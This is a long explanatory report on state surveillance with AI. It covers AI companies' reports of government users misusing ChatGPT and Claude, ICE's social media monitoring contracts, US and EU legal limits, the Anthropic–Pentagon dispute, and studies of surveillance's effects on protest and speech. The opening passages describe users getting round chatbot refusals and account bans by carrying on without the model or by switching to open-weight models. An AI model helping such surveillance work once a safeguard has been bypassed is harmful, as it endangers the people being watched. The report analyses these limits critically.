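A refusal stops a project only if the user has no other way to do the work. In October 2025 the Chinese law-enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

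Banning the user's account has similar limits. Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, but the intelligence service had already installed Lakana 360 and was running it with local models. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not disable the system. The ban may have made the software harder to fix or extend, but nothing suggests it protected anyone whose calls the system was already collecting.

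Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans hindered them. The Chinese law-enforcement user's reports mentioned trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm the trials.

Bans probably still cause some inconvenience. Chinese officials had to use VPNs to reach Claude and ChatGPT, and risked revealing secret work to an American company, so some of them must have thought the services were better or easier to use than the alternatives. But this advantage may not last. According to Axios, all of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable or Mythos. An agency could therefore do the same work with any open-weight model as good as those weaker ones.

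### Cheaper surveillance or new targets

Klein also told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. Most of Anthropic's cases support this. Long before they had chatbots, Chinese agencies were watching Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong followers and Hong Kong's democrats, and Iranian agencies were watching opponents abroad.

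However, lower costs could indirectly change who is targeted. An office that can prepare 50 dossiers a month will probably choose 50 leaders. If it can prepare thousands, it will soon run out of leaders and turn to ordinary members, then to people who know them. The college teacher in the religious-affairs dossiers might be an example, although Chinese agencies also kept files on ordinary believers before they had AI. S2T's platform and Lakana 360 are clearer exceptions to Klein's description, because both cover large numbers of people whom nobody had singled out.

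AI also saves more labour on some tasks than on others. One operator at the religious-affairs desk apparently did a team's work, but the Chinese law-enforcement user described 300 operators in a single province and similar teams elsewhere. Harassing people, running fake accounts and visiting landlords still took a lot of staff.

As with the leaked records, no case shows a state using a model to find somebody like Tomas and then acting on the result. The user at the police academy probably supplied the names, and S2T's platform was only a pilot.

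### What the companies cannot see

Even on its own service, an AI company probably finds careless users more often than careful ones. One member of the religious-affairs group told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. An official who never mentioned an employer and asked only for ordinary-looking translations might never attract attention. Neither company gives the figures needed to estimate how many state users it missed, so a rise in published cases could mean more misuse or just better detection.

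Pundyk and colleagues argue that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI may face similar operations, but that there is no standard form of reporting for comparing them. They also want companies to preserve evidence and warn the communities under surveillance. Apple and Google already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but an AI company would often have to warn people who have never used its products, so the researchers suggest notices to whole communities in languages they can read.

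The companies also have an interest in how their reports make them look. OpenAI's June 2026 report is mainly about fake accounts that criticised American data centres, tariffs and OpenAI itself. Most of their posts got little or no response, but OpenAI used the case to argue that American AI infrastructure is important. Anthropic benefits if readers see it as vigilant, so its admissions of failure, like those in the leaked files, are among the most believable parts of its report.

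Outsiders can check very little of what AI companies report about state users, because the conversations remain private. None of the state agencies in Anthropic's surveillance chapter is American or European. That could be because Western agencies misuse Claude less, because they buy AI openly under contracts that permit what they do, or because Anthropic is less willing to name them, although it has fought the Pentagon over how the military may use Claude.

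## Records from democracies: contracts, court cases and legal limits

American public records show some of what the AI companies' reports leave out. US agencies must advertise most large contracts and publish privacy assessments of many systems that collect personal information, and people who think an agency has broken the law can sue it. The fullest recent records concern Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who have no right to stay in the country.

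### ICE's monitoring contract

On 1 December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor and an investigations lab at UC Berkeley reported on ICE's plan to watch "all social media activities" in real time. According to Maxwell (2026) in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, ICE's work statement of May 2025 allows contractors to take screenshots, use face recognition, locate users, search for deleted posts and write psychological profiles. Contractors also classify posts about ICE as positive, neutral or negative.

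ICE had already published a nearly identical request in 2020, which led to a $5.5 million contract with a company called Barbaricum, according to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025). Baio's *ICE plans to monitor social media for threats and negative comments* reports that ICE approached companies again in November 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. The resulting order went to Amivero, a small Virginia company, in September 2025. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) cites federal contract data that put the order's value at up to $8.19 million over three years, with an average of 15 full-time staff. That figure is plausible because ICE had forecast a contract of $5 million to $10 million.

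In an earlier version of the work statement, ICE justified the monitoring by saying that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over two years and spread from online posts to physical attacks on its offices and employees' homes. The contractor was to watch for threats around the clock and send alerts. When it found a threat, it would search the earlier posts of the person who made it for signs of a "proclivity for violence". Within 24 hours it would send ICE whatever it could find of the person's name, addresses, employer, Social Security number, vehicle and criminal record. If it could not identify the person, it would look for a photograph, a likely city and possible relatives.

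ICE also wanted the contractor's reports to include the "total number of negative references to ICE" and show how sentiment changed over a day, a week or a month. According to YAC News, the May 2025 version also covers a single user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over time. Tracking those would come close to measuring how the user's opinions change, although a change in emotions is not necessarily a change of opinion.

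The earlier version allowed the contractor to read only openly accessible pages and barred it from talking to users, impersonating anyone or getting around a website's restrictions. Those limits seem hard to reconcile with some of what ICE asked for, such as recovering deleted messages or finding out which websites someone had visited before making a threat. Commercial databases, which ICE told the contractor to use, might supply some of this information.

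### Threats and lawful criticism

The contract papers clearly support the claim that ICE looks for threats. They also show that it counts negative posts about the agency, including lawful criticism that threatens nobody. They contain no instruction to compile a file on everyone who criticises the agency. If Tomas lived in Ohio and complained about ICE instead of a district official, his posts would add to the daily total, but he would get a file only if somebody decided that one of them was a threat.

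That decision leaves a lot of room for judgement. ICE's signs of danger included "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". The contractor also had to look for anything suggesting a possible disruption of ICE's operations, which could include a peaceful protest outside an ICE office. But YAC News reports that, according to ICE's privacy assessment of August 2025, every tool the two responsible units use runs searches based on threat-related keywords. If so, the contractor may be selecting far fewer posts than the phrase "all social media activities" implies. No public record shows how many people the contractor has flagged or how many of them were dangerous.

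Evidence that ICE has pursued critics comes mainly from journalists. YAC News cites a Wall Street Journal investigation of August 2026, which found that contractors prepare daily reports and dossiers on people they flag. In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, an online video creator in New York, while she was working at a polling site. They gave her a written warning about a post identifying Jonathan Ross, the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete it. Gonyea refused. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, later said that she had posted Ross's home address. She denies this and has reportedly not been charged.

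The government can also ask a platform for the name behind an account. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'* (2026) reports that the government has ordered social media companies to reveal users' identities in hundreds of cases. Reddit objected to one such demand on free speech grounds. An American official might therefore be able to identify Tomas without using an AI agent to analyse his writing.

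In these cases, officials were reacting to something a person had already published. The cases do not show software picking out a future organiser. Neither does DHS's operation against left-leaning groups in Minnesota, which the New York Times reported in August 2026. According to the summary in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*, undercover agents joined group chats and attended meetings in churches and libraries, and officials obtained more than three years of financial records from an environmental group and a labour union. Prosecutors had not charged any of the organisations. The methods resemble COINTELPRO's intelligence-gathering more than anything that depends on a language model.

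### The government's case

ICE faces violence. In September 2025 a gunman fired on its office in Dallas and killed two detainees. DHS says that since Trump returned to office, assaults on its officers have risen by 1,300%, attacks with vehicles by 3,200% and death threats by 8,000%. It denies trying to suppress free speech or conducting mass surveillance, and says its demands for users' names came from investigations of threats and of people who published officers' personal details.

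An increase of 8,000% means there were 81 times as many threats as before, but that could be a rise from 1 to 81 or from 1,000 to 81,000. DHS would not give the annual count when journalists asked for it. In *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media*, Patel and Ruppert of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute critical of the programme, examined the four examples the agency had published to support the figure. They thought two of the four could conceivably count as death threats. In one of the others, a caller hoped that somebody would publish the personal details of every ICE officer. Four examples cannot show how common serious threats are, but the agency presumably chose strong ones.

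Even if the figures are right, they justify some parts of the contract better than others. One task is to find out how easily a stranger could discover where ICE's leaders live, so that the information can be removed. This protects staff without monitoring critics. Searching for explicit threats is also easy to defend. Counting negative references might help ICE decide when an office needs more guards, but that requires only a total, not a history of anyone's emotions.

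The search for people whose language has "reached a level of concern" is the hardest part to defend. Millions of people criticise ICE and very few will ever attack it, so even a fairly accurate search would flag mostly harmless people, as with the test for protest organisers. However, a search limited to explicit threats would miss some dangerous people, because an attacker may well write angry posts before making any threat.

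Officials can also widen the meaning of violence. Patel and Ruppert report that Kristi Noem, as homeland security secretary, called it violence to reveal agents' identities and to film their operations. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Wall Street Journal that the cases she had seen involved rude remarks and nothing close to a true threat. She may not have seen the most serious cases, and DHS has not published the records that could show how typical her clients are.

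### Screening visa holders

Immigration officials read people's posts to decide who may enter or stay in the country. A foreigner usually has far less legal protection against losing a visa than a citizen has against going to prison.

In March 2025 the State Department began "Catch and Revoke", an initiative to cancel the visas of students it considered supporters of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. It said it would use AI to examine student visa holders' social media. Later that month it told consular officers to review the accounts of everyone applying for a student visa. DHS then confirmed it was analysing posts by people applying for visas or permanent residence. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) notes that the software would search for "extremist" rhetoric or "antisemitic activity", and that it was unclear how officials would define those terms. In September,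 after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the State Department told consular officers to take "appropriate action" over foreigners' comments about it.

The government has said openly that it screens foreigners for their opinions, and these records support that. They contain much less evidence about what the AI does. In *UAW v. Department of State*, filed in October 2025, three unions allege that the government uses automated tools to monitor the online expression of every visa holder and other noncitizen in the country. They want the court to stop the programme and prevent officials from relying on its records. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists the case as still in litigation, so no court has yet confirmed the programme's alleged scale.

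A separate lawsuit by academics' associations produced more evidence because it went to trial. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the associations that had sued. At the trial, an ICE official testified that analysts had taken most of the names they checked from Canary Mission, a private website that lists people it accuses of hostility to Israel, so in those cases at least, officials did not need AI to find their targets.

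According to the Brennan Center for Justice, ICE once planned to monitor 10,000 "high-risk" foreign visitors for as long as they stayed in the country. It originally wanted an algorithm to predict from their posts whether each would be a "positively contributing member of society", but later expected its staff to do the monitoring by hand. A language model could now make that prediction for every visitor, but nobody has shown that it would be any more accurate.

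ICE also uses social media to locate named people it wants to deport, rather than to look for opinions. In October 2025 it asked companies about a separate contract to collect information on people's addresses, vehicles and associates from databases and online accounts. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* describes the aim as obtaining "real-time and mission critical person-specific information".

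### Why the government often needs no warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. But courts generally count something as a search only if officials intrude on what a person could reasonably expect to keep private. Somebody who posts on a public page has no such expectation, so an officer can read the post without a warrant.

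Information that people give to a company also has weaker protection. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to get a suspect's bank records or the numbers dialled from a phone, because the suspect had already shared them with a bank or phone company. In 2018 the court made an exception for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, which can reveal where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

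The government can sometimes avoid that exception by buying the data. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, which companies called data brokers then sell. Patel and Ruppert report that DHS and other agencies believe the 2018 ruling does not apply to purchases, because the government is not forcing anyone to hand over the records. ICE pays millions of dollars for tools from Penlink, whose software combines location data with social media to build a "day-in-the-life" profile. In January 2026, ICE also asked advertising technology companies how their data could support its investigations.

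Purchased data can also link a nickname to a person, as the journalist James Ball explains in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026). If someone connects a TikTok account to a shop to get a discount, or logs in to a delivery service through X, a commercial database may link the account to a real name and perhaps a home address. An official could start with Tomas's public posts, buy the link to his name and then buy a record of his movements, all without asking a judge.

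Other laws fill only part of this gap. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, but makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for lawful speech. But in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue over the Army's surveillance of civilians solely on the grounds that its existence had discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a more concrete harm. That is difficult for people who do not know they are being watched, and ICE states in its privacy assessment that it will not directly notify people whose posts it collects.

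In July 2026 the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center and three individuals sued DHS over its records on protesters and people who observe immigration arrests. They allege that DHS took away some observers' membership of schemes that speed travellers through airport security and border checks. Even a mild penalty like this gives people a specific harm to challenge in court.

### When software can read everything

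For a long time, surveillance produced so much material to read that people had some protection the law did not give them. Ball, who reported on Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency, recalls that the agency struggled to show Congress what its mass collection had achieved. Its best example was a single donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that the agency was collecting more than it could analyse, and that AI removes this limit.

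Another part of ICE has bought a monitoring platform from Zignal Labs, which says it analyses more than 8 billion posts a day. At ten seconds a post, reading them all would take about 2.8 million people working eight-hour shifts. The 15 staff on the Amivero contract could read about 43,000 a day. At the lowest price that Ibrahim and Zaki measured for a hosted language model, processing 8 billion posts would cost about $240,000 a day, or 32 times the most that ICE can spend per day, on average, under the Amivero contract. ICE therefore probably still has to filter posts with keywords or a simpler program before a person or language model reads them closely. But a filter that kept one post in a thousand would leave 8 million a day, which would cost $240 to process at the same price.

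American law focuses mostly on how officials obtained each piece of information, and less on what they can learn by combining millions of pieces. One post about a broken boiler reveals very little about Tomas, but a year of posts, combined with the places he visited and the people he met there, might reveal his politics, his religion and whom he would turn to for help. In its 2018 ruling, the Supreme Court did consider how cheap and revealing phone tracking had become. A judge could apply similar reasoning to a large collection of public posts, but the court called its decision narrow.

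Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to act instead. Its 2026 paper, *Stop the Chill*, proposes a ban on AI sentiment analysis of a whole population's online speech by any police agency that receives federal money. Police could still follow a suspect's public posts. The proposal appeals across party lines because the US Postal Service used AI tools in 2021 to track right-leaning accounts that discussed protests against lockdowns. The ban would probably stop ICE from counting negative references. It would do less to limit searches for threatening keywords, which an agency could say do not measure sentiment, and it would not stop anyone from buying location data.

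### European limits

*Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, concludes that democratic as well as authoritarian governments use surveillance technology in ways that erode human rights. A British case shows how European courts can treat information that people reveal in public. John Catt, a peaceful protester in his eighties, regularly attended demonstrations against an arms company in Brighton, where other people were sometimes violent. He discovered that a police database on "domestic extremism" contained 66 entries mentioning him.

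Catt lost in the UK Supreme Court but won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2019. The judges accepted that the police had reason to collect some of the information at first. However, the police had kept it for years without a definite time limit, although it revealed his political opinions and nobody considered him a danger. The court ruled that this violated his right to a private life, even though he had demonstrated in full view of the police. Under this approach, a government has to show that it obtained the contents of a file lawfully and also justify keeping them.

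The European Union also bans some uses of AI outright. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, contains four bans that might seem to cover the targeting of dissidents:

| What the EU bans | Would this stop a system that ranks Tomas by his posts? |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Probably not, if it predicts lawful protest |
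| Scoring people on social behaviour or predicted traits, if this leads to disproportionate harm or harm in an unrelated setting | Possibly, for example if complaints about heating cost him a passport |
| Using biometric data, such as a face, to infer someone's political opinions | No, because it reads text |
| Real-time face recognition in public places for policing, with exceptions | No |

The EU therefore forbids guessing Tomas's politics from a photograph of his face, but has no equivalent ban on guessing them from his writing. However, European data protection law allows the police to handle information about political opinions only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

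The AI Act also has a large exemption. Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public agency or a private company operates them. A domestic intelligence service looking for future unrest would probably claim this exemption. If a police force then used the same system for ordinary crime, the act would apply to that use. Intelligence services in EU countries must still respect the human rights convention, though a ruling under it can come late, as it did for Catt, who was in his nineties when he won his case.

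### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense also involved the use of AI on legally purchased data. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in 2025, and used Claude on classified networks. In early 2026 it demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

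Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the first exception in a public statement on 26 February. He pointed out that the government could buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out mass surveillance. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in such surveillance, which it called illegal, and that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

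Both sides had a point. Elected governments make military decisions, and a company that could veto individual operations would have power that no voter had given it. But if the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance, a written ban would hardly have restricted it. The two sides may also have meant different things by "mass surveillance". The Pentagon could consider it lawful to buy location records on millions of people and search them with AI, even if that was what Amodei meant by the term.

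On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March. OpenAI meanwhile reached an agreement with the Pentagon and, after criticism, added wording that ruled out the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon therefore accepted such a restriction in at least one contract, although outsiders cannot easily check how either side interprets it.

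Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and scheduled arguments for May. After the rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

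The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it. Neither ruling decided whether officials may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. A victory for Anthropic would therefore protect its right to refuse such work, but would not stop an agency from hiring another company or using an open-weight model to do it.

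## What surveillance does to speech and protest

The US Supreme Court rejected the lawsuit over Army surveillance in 1972 without having to work out how much speech the surveillance had discouraged. Social scientists have tried to measure such effects, usually by comparing places or periods with more surveillance to similar ones with less.

These comparisons can understate or overstate the effect of surveillance. Police send officers where they expect trouble, so a heavily watched town may have more protests than its neighbours even if the surveillance prevents some. Governments also buy equipment after unusually bad unrest, which often dies down by itself, so useless equipment can appear to work. The better studies therefore use cases where one place got more surveillance than another by chance.

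### Secret police and informers

Hager and Krakowski (2024), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, corrected a study of communist Poland that they had first published in 2021. They had counted the secret police officers in each of the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region, and compared the numbers with 276 strikes by the Solidarity trade union between 1980 and 1986. In a municipality that gained an officer, protests rose by 0.16 standard deviations on average. (The standard deviation is a measure of how much a figure typically varies.)

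That might only mean that the police sent officers to restless towns, so the researchers used differences in where Catholic priests had been placed. After the war, the secret police recruited or blackmailed some priests, who then helped them find other informers. The Church had assigned most priests before this began, mainly to fill vacancies, so whether a town had a priest the police could recruit was largely a matter of luck. Towns that had one still had more officers decades later. When the researchers used only the differences in officer numbers linked to these priests, each additional officer seemed to increase protest by 0.154 standard deviations.

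However, they had left their control variables out of one stage of the calculation. The corrected estimate is 0.038, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to 0.14. Surveillance may therefore have slightly reduced protest, made no difference, or increased it by nearly as much as they first reported. Only 216 municipalities had the necessary data, which is too few to tell these possibilities apart.

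The correction did not weaken the researchers' other main result, that officers reduced sabotage. The state made people do "voluntary" work on Saturdays, and the researchers treated low output on those days as sabotage. Each officer reduced sabotage by about 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that opposition groups behaved well so that the police had no excuse for violence. But the Saturday figures cover 1975 to 1979, before Solidarity existed, so fear of getting caught might be a simpler explanation. However, the people they interviewed talked more about anger than fear.

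Interviews and 62 dissidents' testimonies suggest that surveillance could have encouraged protest by making people angry and by giving them a reason to prove that they were not informers. When Kazimierz Świtoń tried to join a Catholic society in Katowice, its members suspected him of working for the police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike. He agreed, and they let him in. This probably applies more to people who already know activists than to someone like Tomas.

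*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) is a study of East Germany after Stasi surveillance ended. The Stasi had more informers per inhabitant in some counties than in others, partly because its district offices recruited at different rates. The study compares counties on either side of district borders, where people otherwise lived in similar conditions. After reunification, people in the counties that had had more informers trusted each other and public institutions less and had lower incomes. The 2016 version also links informers to less social activity, lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

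The comparison assumes that the two sides of a district border did not differ in other important ways, such as how the local party had run the economy. Migration also makes the results harder to interpret. If trusting and enterprising people were the most likely to leave, the counties they left would look poorer and less trusting even if nobody who stayed had changed. The study also did not measure protest, though people who distrust their neighbours would presumably find it harder to organise with them.

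### Digital surveillance in China

A government that cannot identify its committed opponents has an incentive to keep everyone reasonably content. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance weakens this incentive. Spending on pensions, clinics and farming discourages moderate people from joining a protest, but it is expensive because it benefits everyone. Arresting the few radicals whom the moderates would follow is cheaper, if the police can find them. For example, an official who knew who might organise the parents at a school would have less reason to repair its heating.

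Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations, and added software for monitoring websites. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send someone to stop the petitioner. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had completed this phase by 2005, and about 280 completed it later. Xu compared how county budgets changed in the two groups.

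Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose more in the prefectures that finished early, by 11.6% on one method and 3.6% on another, which Xu treats as upper and lower limits. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the same counties and was about 31 million yuan a year lower per county than it would otherwise have been. Agricultural spending was about 10 million yuan lower. There was no clear effect on education spending.

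The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu studied this phase using a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 more detentions per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13. That is a large relative increase, but it comes to only about 63 more known prisoners a year across all 660 counties. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. Other counties may have installed similar cameras by then.

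These results fit the theory, but both measures of repression are rough. The budget figures include spending on ordinary crime-fighting and cover only two years after the first phase ended. Human rights groups compiled the list of prisoners and must have missed many. Xu also could not check whether the police arrested the right people, and did not test whether protests declined afterwards.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news articles, and 28,023 contracts between security agencies and face-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers,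 and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the software reduced later unrest, because the places that bought the most of it also had the most unrest. To get around this, the researchers used local weather, which can make unrest more or less likely when people are protesting elsewhere in China. If face recognition works, weather that favours unrest should produce less of it in prefectures where the police own more of the software.

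The results matched this prediction. A one-standard-deviation increase in the face recognition police had already bought reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. An equivalent increase in a combined measure of software and cameras reduced it by about half, but cameras alone had no effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local government.

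Although the weather varied by chance, police chose whether to buy face recognition, and those that did may also have recruited more informers or put more pressure on known troublemakers. The count of unrest depends on news reports, so a police force that got better at keeping protests out of the news would appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues argue that China seldom censors news of local unrest, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which the authorities probably censor to different degrees. The main result is also statistically borderline in the simplest version of the model, though stronger in some others.

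This study is about face recognition cameras, which can identify people at a demonstration, follow known suspects and frighten others into staying at home, but cannot search a local forum for angry people the authorities do not already know. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, tries to separate the fear that cameras cause from the ability to identify people. The researchers used image-recognition software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests in China. The most heavily monitored places had fewer protests within 200 metres of the cameras, though some protests may have moved 200 to 400 metres away. The number of cameras had no reliable effect on the total number of protests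 in a city. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras.

The researchers conclude that face recognition lets the police target organisers before a protest grows. This is the closest any of these studies comes to early identification, but the data cover purchases, cameras and protests, not whom the police stopped. The same pattern could appear if people who had protested once feared that the police would recognise them next time.

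Another possibility is that cities became better at making their own employees do their jobs. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University. Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who monitor households and settle disputes. Some cities now track these workers by GPS and make them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang found that protests fell in cities that introduced such tracking, although the summary does not give the size of the decline.

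Zhang's result suggests one way to deal with officers who report visits that never took place. It also makes the studies of face recognition harder to interpret. A city that buys cameras and matching software may start tracking its grid workers at about the same time. If so, some of the fall in protest would be due to more diligent patrols.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. The imports coincide with a decline in the quality of those countries' institutions. This does not show that the imports caused the decline, because a government that is already becoming more repressive would probably buy more surveillance equipment.

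### Chilling effects

Governments often jail a critic partly to frighten everybody else. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, examined whether this worked in Saudi Arabia, which has imprisoned and tortured activists, religious leaders and journalists for what they wrote online. Their data include more than 300 million tweets and Google search records from 2010 to 2017. The well-known people who had been imprisoned were deterred and dissented less online afterwards. But their Twitter followers became more critical of the ruling family and more likely to call for a change of regime. Other prominent critics carried on, and the arrests drew attention to the prisoners' causes.

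This is the clearest measured case of a backlash, but it covers only what people wrote. Posting a tweet, especially under a nickname, is much safer than joining a demonstration. The followers had chosen to read these critics before the arrests, so they were probably more sympathetic to them than most Saudis were. If the police detained Tomas, who has no such audience, few people outside his family and workplace might notice.

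Surveillance can also change what people read, even when nobody has been arrested. In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal PRISM, a US programme for monitoring internet communications. Penney's *Chilling Effects* examined whether people then avoided sensitive subjects on Wikipedia. Penney used a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism-related terms to choose 48 English articles on topics such as dirty bombs and eco-terrorism. In a separate survey, 415 people rated how sensitive the topics were.

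*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, explains the method. The 48 articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the monthly figures before June 2013 and another to those afterwards, and found a gap of more than 30% between the lines at that point. Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia as a whole to check that readers had not simply been using the site less. In comments quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Penney said that the revelations were also associated with a longer-term and "possibly even permanent" decrease.

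The main weakness is that the figures include only desktop visits, at a time when readers were switching to phones. This could explain much of the long-term decline, but it explains a sudden drop less convincingly. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 might matter more. If it sent unusual numbers of readers to articles about terrorism, views would have fallen in the following months anyway, and a comparison with all of Wikipedia would not show this. An earlier study of Google searches, whose design Penney adapted, found a fall of only 5% for sensitive terms, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

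Experiments let researchers control who hears about surveillance instead of waiting for a leak. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) surveyed more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital and in-person surveillance made the students less willing to take part in civic activities, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce their trust in others or their view that the regime was legitimate. This suggests that software might silence people with less of the social damage that informers did in East Germany, although a questionnaire cannot reproduce the experience of finding out that a friend was an informer.

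Digital surveillance can make a government less popular. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, reports that people supported digital control much less after learning more about it. Support fell more for surveillance than for censorship, and fell most among people who felt the measures were aimed at them personally. This gives governments a reason to keep their methods secret.

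The deterrent effect of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, find that surveillance in China makes people more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risks. Someone who has jaywalked under a camera for a year without a fine might reasonably stop worrying. People may not get used to political surveillance in the same way, because one arrest could revive the fear.

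These experiments concern digital surveillance in general, so they do not isolate how people react to an AI system that reads their posts and judges their opinions. Someone who avoids particular words to get past a keyword filter might feel that no wording is safe from a language model and stop writing about politics altogether. Alternatively, people might find software less intimidating than a police officer who knows their name.

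### Does surveillance slow social change?

In his July 2026 essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI will be able to watch almost everything people do in public and much of what they do in private, understand what they write, and punish them immediately for breaking rules. He says people will then censor themselves and conform.

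Same-sex relationships and marijuana were once illegal, and many people considered them immoral. Over several decades more people came to accept them, and the law changed later. Schneier thinks this could happen only because some people were able to break the old rules and show others that nothing terrible followed. If AI surveillance prevents such experiments, he concludes, "social progress becomes impossible".

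Researchers have measured parts of the step from surveillance to self-censorship, and the falls in Wikipedia reading and Google searches support it, as do the Chinese students' answers. The results from East Germany suggest that some social effects of surveillance can last for decades, but those researchers measured trust, work and income, not whether people in heavily watched counties were slower to accept new ideas. The essay reports no measurements, and none of the other studies described here tests whether surveillance slows changes in moral opinion.

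"Impossible" is also too strong. American police raided gay bars for decades, and the FBI kept files on early gay rights groups, but the movement still grew. Schneier answers that those methods were primitive compared with modern AI. That is reasonable, since the police never saw most of what happened in private homes, but it means there is no close historical test of the prediction.

Unlike early identification, chilling effects do not depend on the software being accurate. If Tomas thinks the government has software that can detect disloyalty, he may stop posting even if the software is no better than guessing. A government could therefore suppress some speech by announcing a system that did not work, at least until people noticed that nothing happened to those who ignored it.

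### Why the results differ

The studies measured different behaviour under different kinds of surveillance, so some of their disagreements may not be real:

| Place | What the authorities did | What happened | Did the people affected already have an audience or organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Stationed secret police in towns | Less sabotage; possibly more protest | Yes, Solidarity from 1980 |
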